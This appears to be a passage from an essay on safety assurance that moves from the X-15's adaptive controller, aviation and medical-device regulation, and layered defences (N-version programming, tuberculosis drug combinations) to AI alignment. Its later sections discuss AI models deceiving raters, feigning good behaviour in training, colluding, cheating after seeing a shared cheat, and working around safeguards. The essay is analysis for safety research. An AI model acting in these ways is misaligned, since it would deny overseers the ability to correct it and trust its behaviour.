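The theorem applies equally to adaptive and static systems, including programs for autopilots and reactor controls, and engineers have still proved useful facts about some of those programs. A single pass through a frozen network is easier in theory, because it takes a fixed number of steps and always stops. If the network's inputs have a limited length, somebody could in principle check them all. In practice, a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different inputs of just 100 fragments each. That is too many to check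 one by one, and the network lacks any simple structure that would let a proof cover many inputs at once. Programmers can write ordinary code to be easy to check, but developers usually train a network only to perform well.

Even a correct proof covers only a formal description of the system and its surroundings. The proof about the dose limiter assumes that the pump delivers the commanded amount and that the hospital has set the right maximum for the patient. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood programs, but had not yet done so for any. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, behaves as its specification requires. But Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how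 often a "proved" property turns out to be false in use.

AI can now write long computer-checked proofs, so the labour of producing them should become less of an obstacle. That will help most where people can already state what they want to prove, as they can for a dose limiter or the core of an operating system. For a general assistant, the developer would first need a formal definition of harm, and if that definition were poor, the proof would be no more reassuring than a perfect score on a badly designed test.

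## Systems that change after they are approved

A test or proof covers a system as it was when examined, and may no longer apply if the system changes. Aircraft engineers have faced this problem since the 1950s, when they began building controllers that alter their own settings in flight. These controllers adjust only a handful of numbers, compared with the billions of weights a neural network may have, so engineers can trace step by step how adaptation helps and how it goes wrong.

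### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and from there it could climb above 350,000 feet. The air at that height is so thin that a movement of the tail surfaces has almost no effect, though the same movement would turn the aircraft sharply at lower altitudes. The tail quickly regains its force during re-entry.

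A controller steadies such an aircraft by moving the tail to oppose unwanted rotation. Its gain is the amount of tail movement for a given amount of rotation. If the gain is too low, the aircraft keeps swinging. If it is too high, the tail overcorrects and the aircraft shakes. Two of the three X-15s had a conventional fixed-gain system. The third had a Honeywell controller called the MH-96, which set its own gain:

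1. When the pilot moved the stick, a small circuit worked out how fast a well-behaved aircraft would rotate in response.
2. The controller compared this with the measured rotation, multiplied the difference by the gain, and moved the tail accordingly.
3. Another circuit raised the gain until the system began a small, fast oscillation, which meant that it was on the verge of instability.
4. That circuit then lowered the gain just enough to keep the oscillation small, and went on adjusting it throughout the flight.

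The engineers therefore did not need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately in advance. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reviews the 65 flights that used the MH-96. The system helped most during re-entry, when it damped the aircraft's swings before the air became dense enough to make them dangerous. One pilot wrote that it left him time for checking his instruments and even for "sightseeing". In a simulator, it kept the X-15 flyable even when engineers changed the aerodynamics so much that a pilot could not have controlled the aircraft unaided.

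In denser air, pilots rated the fixed-gain aircraft about as highly as the one with the MH-96, because both systems stopped the swings quickly enough.

The gain was also wrong much of the time, because the oscillation was only a proxy for the edge of instability, and other things could imitate or hide it. Electrical noise or a sharp movement of the stick could push the gain down when the aircraft needed more control. A large, slow command could hide the oscillation, and so could slack in the mechanical linkage, which could leave the gain at its maximum well into re-entry.

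If the gain was too high, the controller could command the tail to move faster than it was able to. The corrections then arrived late and added to the swings they were supposed to stop. On two flights this left the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and the pitch corrections were using all their available movement.

### The fatal flight

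On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the third X-15 to 266,000 feet. On the way up, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls. Near the top of the climb the nose drifted to the right, and the aircraft was soon descending at right angles to its flight path. It went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet but was upside down in a steep dive. The MH-96 then began a sustained oscillation that prevented him from pulling out. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet, and Adams was killed.

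NASA's 1971 report attributes the break-up to the fault seen on the two earlier flights. Right after the spin, the controller's commands used up the tail's available movement. Nothing then damped the aircraft's motions, which continued until the forces exceeded its structural limits.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky looked for a cause that would explain the whole flight. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, and assumed that the electrical disturbance had made one tail surface 80 per cent less effective. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its path near the peak, and fell into a spin with the same kind of oscillation. On this account, the aircraft had changed by more than the MH-96 could adjust for. But the simulation shows only one way the accident could have happened, because the 80 per cent loss was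 assumed and the simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, whereas Adams recovered from his. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), the same three researchers write more cautiously of how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) gives more weight to the electrical system, the instruments and the pilot's decisions. NASA's summary of this reanalysis traces the disturbance to a motor in a scientific experiment on the wing. The motor had a high-voltage part that arced in thin air. The experiment had flown on the X-15 before without trouble, but only at lower altitudes. Engineers had also modified an important cockpit instrument for the research, and it did not show which mode it was in. Ground staff did not tell Adams about some of the faults they saw, because they assumed he knew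 more than they did.

This is the most convincing account of how the aircraft got into the spin, because it identifies a specific piece of hardware and explains why a skilled pilot might have let the nose drift. It also gives the adaptive controller a smaller role in the accident. A fixed-gain X-15 with the same faulty experiment and instrument could perhaps have entered the same spin. The MH-96 mattered most afterwards, when its oscillation prevented recovery. Engineers had regarded that oscillation as harmless in itself. Orr says they could have predicted it with a pencil-and-paper method already in use, and that a designer today who relied only on simulation might miss it.

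The accident record alone provides little evidence about whether adaptation made the X-15 more dangerous. The MH-96 flew on 65 of the programme's nearly 200 flights. If every flight had carried the same risk, the one fatal accident would still have had about a one-in-three chance of happening on one of those 65.

### A proof of stability

Nobody had proved that the MH-96 would keep the aircraft stable. Control theorists have since designed adaptive controllers with proofs of stability, and the proof for a very simple one shows how the reasoning works.

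Let x be an error, such as unwanted rotation, and let ẋ be its rate of change. The controller applies a correction u:

ẋ = ax + u.

The number a describes the aircraft, and the designer does not know it. If a is positive and there is no correction, the error grows exponentially. The controller uses

u = −kx and k̇ = γx²,

where k is the gain and γ, a positive number, sets how fast the gain adapts. The gain rises for as long as there is an error. Once k is greater than a, the error shrinks. It remains to show that neither the error nor the gain can run away in the meantime. The proof uses a quantity that behaves rather like energy:

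V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ).

Here k* is any fixed number greater than a. The controller doesn't need to know it, since it appears only in the proof. The rate of change of V is

V̇ = xẋ + (k − k*)k̇/γ = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = (a − k*)x².

Because k* is greater than a, this is never positive. V therefore never exceeds its starting value, which limits both x and k. V also keeps falling while there is any error, and it can't fall below zero, so the error must shrink to zero. The proof works for every value of a, so the controller can stabilise an aircraft whose behaviour its designer does not know.

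Take a = 2 per second, and start with an error of 1 and a gain of 0. The equations then give the results in the second and third columns of this table:

| Adaptation rate γ | Largest error | Final gain | If the controls respond 0.1 seconds late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 4.2 | Error still dies away |
| 100 | 1.02 | 12.2 | Error oscillates and grows |

Faster adaptation looks better in every column except the last. The proof assumes that corrections take effect immediately. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, a fixed gain works only between 2 and about 14.5. Above that, each correction arrives so late that it reinforces the next swing. With γ = 100, the gain passes 14.5 after about 0.12 seconds, when the first corrections have barely begun to act. The error starts to oscillate, and as it grows, the rule raises the gain further.

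Even the slow version can fail eventually. If sensor noise keeps the measured x² at an average of 0.01, the gain rises by 0.01 a second even though nothing is wrong with the aircraft. At that rate, the gain drifts from 4.2 to the limit in about 17 minutes.

In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that the leading adaptive controllers of the day could become unstable despite having valid stability proofs. They simulated the controllers on systems with some additional fast behaviour that the designers' equations had left out, so the proofs no longer applied. Small, persistent disturbances then caused the controllers' gains to drift until the system became unstable.

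Engineers face the same compromise in practice. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, writes that fast adaptation often produces rapid oscillation, and that engineers can usually find the right balance only in detailed simulations. A controller that is performing well also has little error left to learn from, and may start fitting its settings to noise. To prevent this, engineers can add a deliberate disturbance, which makes the flight less smooth, or stop the learning when the error is small.

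Dydek and colleagues included several such protections in a modern controller for the X-15. The new controller starts from a conventional one with gains calculated at ten points along the planned flight. An upper limit on the adaptive settings keeps them from drifting away. When the tail reaches the end of its travel, the controller calculates how much of the error this causes and does not adapt to that part. In the simulation where the MH-96 lost control, the new controller completed the flight almost as well as it did with an undamaged tail.

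One simulated failure can't support Dydek and colleagues' conclusion that all of the programme's flights would have been safe with such a controller. They knew which failure to prepare for, and their equations could represent it. A simple control program also replaced the pilot, so the simulation left out the confusing instrument. Their result does show that adaptation didn't make the MH-96's weaknesses inevitable.

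### Learned and learning systems

Civil aviation has mostly avoided the problem by limiting what can change. With gain scheduling, engineers work out a table of controller settings, called gains, in advance, and the flight computer selects among them according to speed, altitude and other conditions. The aircraft's behaviour varies, but engineers have tested every setting the computer can use. When Jacklin wrote in 2008, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not certified any fully adaptive flight controller for civil use. He observed that software able to save a damaged aircraft could also make an undamaged one impossible to fly.

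The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, issued in 2024, makes a similar distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI. Learned AI is trained beforehand and does not change in use. It goes through safety assurance like other parts of an aircraft. The developer may collect data in service and train a better version, but must provide assurance for each new version before aircraft use it. Learning AI keeps changing in service, so nobody can examine every version, and the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA suggests this may require new regulations, such as continuous monitoring or repeated certification. It treats learning AI as a lower priority and expected it to remain at an early research stage for more than three years.

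The main technical standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, excludes AI that keeps learning in use. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two bodies writing the standard, the first edition covers only models that humans train offline on labelled examples. It also excludes any function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, the two most serious of aviation's five categories of failure. A later edition is to cover more methods, such as reinforcement learning.

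Even this limited standard has been slow to arrive. The joint committee began work in 2019, and the first ballot on the text drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The delay reflects opacity as much as adaptation. Aviation engineers normally trace each piece of software back to a requirement, but they can't do this for a network's weights, even if the weights never change. If the network is frozen, they can partly compensate by extensively testing the exact version that will fly.

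### Approving a plan for change

US medical regulators have gone further by approving some changes in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A significant change normally requires a new submission. Since December 2022, however, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission.

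The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts. Here they are for an invented program that looks for skin cancer in photographs:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer will retrain the program so that it also works with new models of camera.
- **Modification protocol.** Each new version must find at least 95 per cent of the cancers in a set of test images, without more false alarms than before. The images come from clinics that supplied none of the training data.
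- **Impact assessment.** Retraining could make the program worse on older cameras, so the manufacturer will test those separately and go back to the previous version if performance drops.

The guidance also covers "continuous learning", in which software makes the changes automatically. According to Healthcare Dive, manufacturers should specify whether each change will be automatic or manual, and whether it will be the same everywhere or vary between clinics or patients. The FDA issued the current version of the guidance in August 2025.

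Another rule addresses gradual drift. Many devices are allowed onto the US market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change plan, the new one must be substantially equivalent to the version the FDA originally reviewed, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a series of small changes, each compared with the last, could produce a device very different from any that a regulator had examined.

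Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, but couldn't say why there were so few. The number of plans also doesn't show that automatic learning is safe, since a plan may cover only manual updates.

The approach suits devices with a narrow purpose. The skin-cancer program has a clear task, and doctors can establish the right answer for each test image. There is no comparable test to show whether a new version of a general assistant is still safe for everything people use it for. By June 2026, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, but apparently none that used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

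### What still changes in a frozen language model

By the FAA's definition, a language model with frozen weights is learned AI. Its answers depend on its input as well as its weights, however, and much of that input can change after approval:

- **The conversation.** Earlier messages and worked examples alter later answers.
- **Stored memory.** Some assistants save notes about a user or a task and load them into later conversations.
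- **Outside material.** An agent may read web pages, shared files and messages from other agents.
- **The surrounding product.** The developer can rewrite the model's standing instructions, change its safety filters or give it new tools without touching the weights.

The MH-96's circuits and its rule for changing the gain stayed the same throughout a flight, and only the stored gain changed. An assistant with a memory also follows fixed rules while its stored information changes. But the MH-96's gain for each axis was a single number between a minimum and a maximum, and engineers could study the whole range. An assistant's memory can hold almost any text, and nobody knows how to calculate the worst effect it might have.

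That effect can be large. In Vaid's experiments, most agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat in a shared file, although their weights had not changed. A certificate for the model alone would not have covered this change in behavior.

Changes of this kind are at least easy to undo. A developer can delete the stored notes and start a fresh conversation, which returns the model to the state that testers examined. The developer could do this before every dangerous task, or let the agent keep only notes that somebody has checked. With either precaution, the agent would lose some useful experience.

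### Adaptation as a safeguard

A fixed design can also be dangerous, because conditions may change. Jacklin lists damaged aircraft among the main reasons for developing adaptive controllers. Engineers can prepare a table of gains for different speeds and altitudes, but not for every way a wing or tail might break. An adaptive controller can estimate how the damaged aircraft responds.

NASA took this approach for its Space Launch System, the rocket built to carry astronauts towards the Moon. A review of launch failures from 1990 to 2002 had found that better guidance and control might have lessened the effects of more than 40 per cent of the failures caused by malfunctions in other systems. NASA's engineers kept a conventional fixed-gain controller and added a simple adaptive part that increases the controller's response if the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and reduces it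 if an unwanted oscillation appears. In 2013 they tested it on a modified F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's motion through more than 100 trajectories. Because the fixed controller does most of the steering, the adaptive part can do less harm than the MH-96 could.

The psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby gave a general argument for flexible control in the 1950s, which he called the law of requisite variety. Suppose D different disturbances can strike a system and its controller has R possible responses. Suppose also that any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. The number of different outcomes is then at least

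D / R.

A controller with three responses to twelve possible disturbances can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below four. It needs twelve responses, one for each disturbance, to guarantee a single safe outcome. By this reasoning, a safeguard with few responses cannot control a system that can go wrong in many ways.

But good passive safeguards are designed to make the second assumption of Ashby's law false. A weak link in a nuclear weapon responds to heat only by melting, so hundreds of different fires all leave the weapon unable to detonate. Fixed safeguards can therefore handle great variety when one simple change makes every case safe. The law is a stronger argument for adaptation where no such change exists, as with an aircraft that has to keep flying. Even there, it shows only that the controller needs enough responses, not that it will select the right one, and the MH-96 often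 set the wrong gain.

People provide much of this flexibility in existing systems, as the operators at Davis-Besse did when they restarted the pumps by hand. In 1989 an engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems, leaving the crew with no normal flight controls and no procedure for flying without them. The pilots steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, where 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. On one X-15 flight, when electrical noise disrupted the MH-96, the pilot stopped using its automatic control of the small steering rockets and worked them by hand.

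Adaptation can also hide faults from operators. During the X-15 programme, NASA recorded ten failures in the MH-96's electronics, and pilots noticed only one. Backup circuits and automatic changes in gain compensated for most of the others. That kept the aircraft flying, but a pilot who doesn't notice a failure doesn't know how little margin is left. An adaptive safeguard should therefore show how much it is compensating, for example with a warning light that comes on when a gain nears its limit.

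### The price of a quick correction

Developers can also correct software far faster than they can rebuild hardware. Half of the US nuclear stockpile still lacked the modern safety design in 1990, about 16 years after Sandia urged the government to refit or retire older weapons. By contrast, when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. This speed is an advantage of AI systems over reactors and bombs, at least while the developer controls the running copies and the harm is slow enough for somebody to step in.

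Quick updates can spread faults just as quickly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand.

Each correction can also invalidate earlier evidence, though this problem is less visible. If a claim about a failure rate requires 3,000 trials without a failure, and a developer releases ten new versions for which none of the old results hold, keeping the claim current requires another 30,000 trials. A system that changes continuously is even harder to test, because its failure rate may differ from one moment to the next.

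Engineers can reuse old test results if they can show that a change affects only one part of the system. They can often show this for ordinary software whose parts interact little. It is much harder with a neural network, because training on a narrow subject can change behaviour on unrelated ones. For example, models trained on insecure code began to give violent advice. A small correction to a model's weights can therefore require a wide range of new tests.

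Frequent updates also make it more likely that a harmful one passes testing. Suppose one proposed update in ten makes a system more dangerous, and testers miss one in twenty of those. Each proposed update then has a one-in-200 chance of being harmful and passing testing. Over a year, the chance of at least one such update is about 6 per cent with monthly updates and 84 per cent with daily ones.

Delaying an urgent correction can be worse than releasing it with less evidence. Returning to an earlier version partly avoids this choice, because that version has already been tested and has a record in use. Developers can keep the old version ready and release each new one to a small share of users first. Returning to the old version works when the update introduced the fault. If the old version has the same fault, or if users and attackers have changed their behaviour since it was tested, the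 developer has to correct the system and collect new evidence.

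## Layered safeguards against a system that adapts to them

In the early 1950s Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), distinguished between two kinds of devil. The Augustinian devil is mere disorder. Nature can be hard to understand, but it doesn't change its behaviour to confuse the people studying it. The Manichaean devil, named after a religion that saw evil as a power in its own right, is an opponent who will bluff or change tactics to win. Wiener thought this difference explained why he was good at science and bad at chess, since one careless move can lose a chess game, whereas a physicist can make mistakes for years and still succeed with one good idea.

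Multiplying the failure probabilities of safeguards works well when the hazard doesn't adapt to them. Suppose that things can go wrong in a million equally likely ways, and that each of three safeguards fails in 10,000 of them, independently of the others. On average, one of the million ways defeats all three safeguards. An accident will happen that way only once in a million times, but an opponent will look for that way and, after finding it, use it every time.

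How long the search takes depends on what the opponent learns from each try. A padlock with three dials, each numbered from 0 to 99, has a million combinations. A thief who learns only whether the whole lock has opened may have to try them all. But if each dial clicks at the right number, the thief can solve the dials one at a time and needs at most 300 tries, even though the three numbers are still independent.

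Nuclear weapons need protection against both accidents and deliberate misuse. A strong link opens only for a particular pattern of pulses. Lightning cannot learn that pattern, but a thief or a disloyal soldier might. US weapons therefore also have use controls, such as coded locks that block arming and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. With a six-digit code and a limit of five attempts (numbers invented for this example), someone guessing has a five in a million chance of success. People can adapt to use controls, for instance by bribing someone who knows the code, but the weapon has no aims of its own and does nothing to help them. The worry with advanced AI is that the system itself may try to get around its safeguards.

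### Programs that share mistakes

Independence can fail even without an opponent. Software engineers once hoped to get independent safeguards by having several teams write the same program and letting the programs vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write the same part of a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

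Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

Some pairs overlapped far more than this average. In a million tests, one program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. Instead, the California program failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginia program failed on.

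The students had found the same things difficult. One task was to decide whether three radar points lay on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two may lie in the same direction (an angle of zero) or in opposite directions (180 degrees), and more than one student forgot the second case. About half of all the faults involved at least two programs, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame.

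Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, explain why engineers can assume that some failures are independent but not others. Two computers with separate housings and power supplies are unlikely to break down at the same moment. Programming mistakes come from human reasoning, so there is no comparable physical reason to expect two people to make them in different places.

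AI programmers share mistakes too. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was in calculating the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger if the points form a long, flat triangle. Programs from different companies and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

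Voting still made the software about three times as reliable. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and counted a failure whenever at least two of the three were wrong. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Under the multiplication rule, which assumes independent failures, it would have fallen to about 0.3, an improvement of more than a thousandfold.

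Both experiments used the same small programming problem, so the size of the overlap may differ on other problems. But the overlap appeared again when AI agents replaced students 40 years later, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one group of programmers.

### Several drugs at once

Doctors have a layered defence that often works against a population that adapts to it. Tuberculosis bacteria can't plan, but random mutation produces a great many variants. By the time a patient has symptoms, the lungs may contain ten billion bacteria, and now and then a mutation during cell division makes one resistant to a drug. *Spontaneous Emergence of Multiple Drug Resistance in Tuberculosis before and during Therapy* (Colijn, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) uses the following mutation rates for the two most important drugs. The last column is simple multiplication.

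| Resistance to | Chance per cell division | Expected number in ten billion divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Isoniazid | 2.25 × 10⁻⁸ | 225 |
| Rifampicin | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 33 |
| Both, in one division | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.0000007 |

A patient who takes only isoniazid almost certainly has some resistant bacteria already. The drug kills their competitors, so they multiply. Adding rifampicin kills these bacteria too, unless one of them also resists rifampicin. Multiplying the rates of resistance to each drug suggests that fewer than one patient in a million would have such a bacterium. Multiplying makes sense because resistance to each drug comes from a separate mutation, and neither mutation protects against the other drug.

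A single drug may occasionally act like two drugs used together. *Comparative fitness analysis of D-cycloserine resistant mutants* reports that resistance to D-cycloserine arises only about once in 100 billion cell divisions. One possible explanation is that the drug attacks two targets that the bacterium needs to survive. Another is that very few mutations can produce resistance.

In tuberculosis trials around 1950, Britain's Medical Research Council showed the benefit of combining streptomycin with para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS). Kerantzas and Jacobs (2017), in *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis*, report that after 120 days, 70 per cent of patients on streptomycin alone had streptomycin-resistant infections, compared with at most 9 per cent of those who also took PAS. When the next drug, isoniazid, was used alone, resistance also appeared in 70 per cent of cases after three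 months. When doctors gave all three drugs together for one to two years, relapse rates fell as low as 4 per cent.

The drugs lose most of this advantage if doctors give them one after another:

1. Isoniazid kills nearly all the bacteria and leaves about 225 resistant ones.
2. These multiply to ten billion, all of them resistant to isoniazid.
3. During this regrowth, about 33 of them also become resistant to rifampicin.
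4. The doctor switches to rifampicin, which kills the others and leaves bacteria that neither drug can stop.

When the two drugs are taken together, bacteria can become resistant to both only through a coincidence with odds of less than one in a million. When the drugs are taken one after the other, resistance to both takes only two steps, each almost certain. The thief with the clicking padlock has the same advantage. Bacteria can also gain it when patients have the right prescription but skip some of their pills, receive counterfeits, or have lung cavities that only one of the drugs reaches.

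Simple multiplication is too optimistic even for patients who take both drugs correctly. A bacterium can acquire the two mutations in separate divisions. If resistance to isoniazid arises early in the infection, the resistant bacterium may have many descendants by diagnosis, and any of them can acquire the other mutation. The immune system also kills bacteria all the time, so producing ten billion living bacteria takes far more than ten billion divisions. Allowing for both effects, Colijn and colleagues estimate that doubly resistant bacteria arise before treatment in 1 to 10 of every 100,000 patients.

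Resistance to at least one drug is much more common in practice. *Insights into the processes that drive the evolution of drug resistance* cites a clinical study of 1,671 infections that were initially susceptible to four main drugs. During standard treatment, 62 of them (3.7 per cent) acquired some form of resistance.

Combination therapy has also sometimes failed against HIV, which mutates very quickly. *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* examines a trial in which 327 patients took three drugs together. Within two years, 79 of them had drug-resistant virus, and often it was resistant to only one or two of the drugs. In those cases, the virus had grown even though the patient was taking a drug that should still have stopped it. This may be because drug levels vary over time and between parts of the body, which would sometimes leave the virus exposed to fewer than three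 drugs.

Tuberculosis treatment is nevertheless a success for layered defence. According to Kerantzas and Jacobs, today's four-drug treatment typically cures 85 per cent of new cases that aren't drug-resistant, and can cure as many as 98 per cent. The drugs don't adapt, but they work because a bacterium that can survive only one of them can still be killed by the others.

### Removing the easy first steps

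Steinhardt says that doctors should not give low doses of antibiotics, because some bacteria will survive and evolve resistance. By analogy, he advises AI developers to avoid situations in which each small step towards bad behaviour brings a small reward, and to make the first step disadvantageous.

The Medical Research Council's trials support him in the case of bacteria. When patients also took streptomycin, 5 grams of PAS a day was enough for effective treatment. But after five months, 41 per cent of patients on that dose had streptomycin-resistant infections, compared with 7 per cent of those on 20 grams. A doctor who looked only at patients' recovery would have seen little reason to give the larger dose.

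In AI training, the equivalent of a low dose would be to start with careless human raters and gradually replace them with better ones. A model could learn crude deceptions that fooled the careless raters, then refine them as the raters improved. If the raters were good from the start, only a sophisticated deception would be rewarded. Training would be much less likely to produce one, because it mostly strengthens behaviour that already works a little.

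This advice is sensible but gets harder to follow as models become more capable. Once a model can do work that no available rater can judge properly, developers have no high-quality oversight to start with. A combination of weaker checks might replace it, provided a deception that fools one check does not usually fool the rest.

### Which alignment techniques fail together

Several AI companies now describe their safety work as defence in depth. Adding techniques gives no extra protection if they all fail under the same conditions, and Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether the available ones are different enough for this approach to work.

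Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for making a model behave as its developers intend:

- Human feedback: people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
- AI feedback: another model rates the answers, following principles that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong training: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, which developers hope will learn the intended task without copying the supervisor's mistakes.
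- Debate: two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers look for patterns of internal activity linked to traits such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- Iterated amplification: a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for AI helpers, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined result, then repeat the process.
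- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own.

They then consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share a column here because their results are identical.

| Could this condition defeat the technique? | Human feedback | AI feedback, weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Iterated amplification | Scientist AI |
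|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to pay for safety | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Models feign good behaviour from early in training | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Narrow training causes emergent misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
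| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good behaviour does not carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are easy to add to today's models, but they share nearly all their weaknesses. All three take a model already trained on a huge body of text and adjust it using judgements of its answers. If those judgements are wrong, or the model only appears to adopt them, all three can fail, so combining them adds less protection than combining safeguards with different weaknesses.

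Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. The only condition that clearly makes both fail is that good behaviour does not carry over to new situations. But Dung and Mai know of no demonstration that anyone has built debate into a highly capable general model. Scientist AI and iterated amplification also have few clear weaknesses, but Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and amplification needs a person to break up every task. Companies that fear falling behind their competitors are unlikely to accept either drawback.

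These are the judgements of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory, and some are debatable. Their comparison lists iterated amplification as safe from feigned good behaviour and collusion, but they write in the accompanying discussion that it may be prone to both. The comparison also treats all seven conditions alike, although some may be far more likely than others.

Two techniques that share a weakness may not always fail on the same occasions. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the mistake about straight lines made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times. To measure how much protection a combination of alignment techniques provides, researchers would have to test them on the same cases and count how often they fail together. Without that count, nobody can justify multiplying the techniques' failure rates.

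The comparison also leaves out testing, monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. Some of these may fail for different reasons. The hospital's dose limiter, for instance, does not rely on the model's honesty.

### A model that considers its own training

To feign good behaviour during training, a model would have to consider how training might change it. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* with Apollo Research. While reading records of standard tests, they noticed that GLM-5.3, a language model, occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its conduct in training would shape later models. OpenAI has reported similar reasoning in one of its internal models during reinforcement learning.

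In Højmark and Newman's examples, the model appeared to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, so this is not evidence that either model opposed its developers. The researchers warn that the same kind of reasoning could help a model preserve bad goals, and they urge developers to look for it throughout training, not only in the finished model.

The finding weakens the comparison with bacteria. A population of bacteria becomes resistant because a drug kills the susceptible bacteria, and no bacterium can prepare for a drug that the doctor has not yet prescribed. Combination therapy takes advantage of this. A model that can reason about its training might change its behaviour before a safeguard has caught it, and might plan for several safeguards at once without needing a reward for getting past each one. Developers therefore can't assume that combining safeguards will work as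 well against such a model as combining drugs does against bacteria, even if the safeguards are quite different from each other.

### What developers can do that doctors cannot

AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in a 2023 essay that AI should be easy to control, largely because developers have far more access to it than people have to most things they try to control. A developer can read every weight in a network, run copies of it in any situation, and change whatever seems wrong, whereas a doctor can't inspect every bacterium in a patient's lungs and rewrite the dangerous ones.

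Ordinary training already uses this access to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the model's score, then adjusts all the weights in the direction that improves it. Belrose and Pope think this would make a secret plan hard to sustain, because training would tend to redirect the parts of the network devoted to the plan toward something useful for the task.

There is some evidence that access to a model's weights and training data helps people find hidden objectives. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a hidden objective into a language model and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with this access succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. But the teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained clues that a developer might not have if a bad goal arose by accident.

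Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a mathematical framework for working out which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. If the framework proves reliable, developers could remove the cause of a bad trait instead of trying to train the trait away after it appears.

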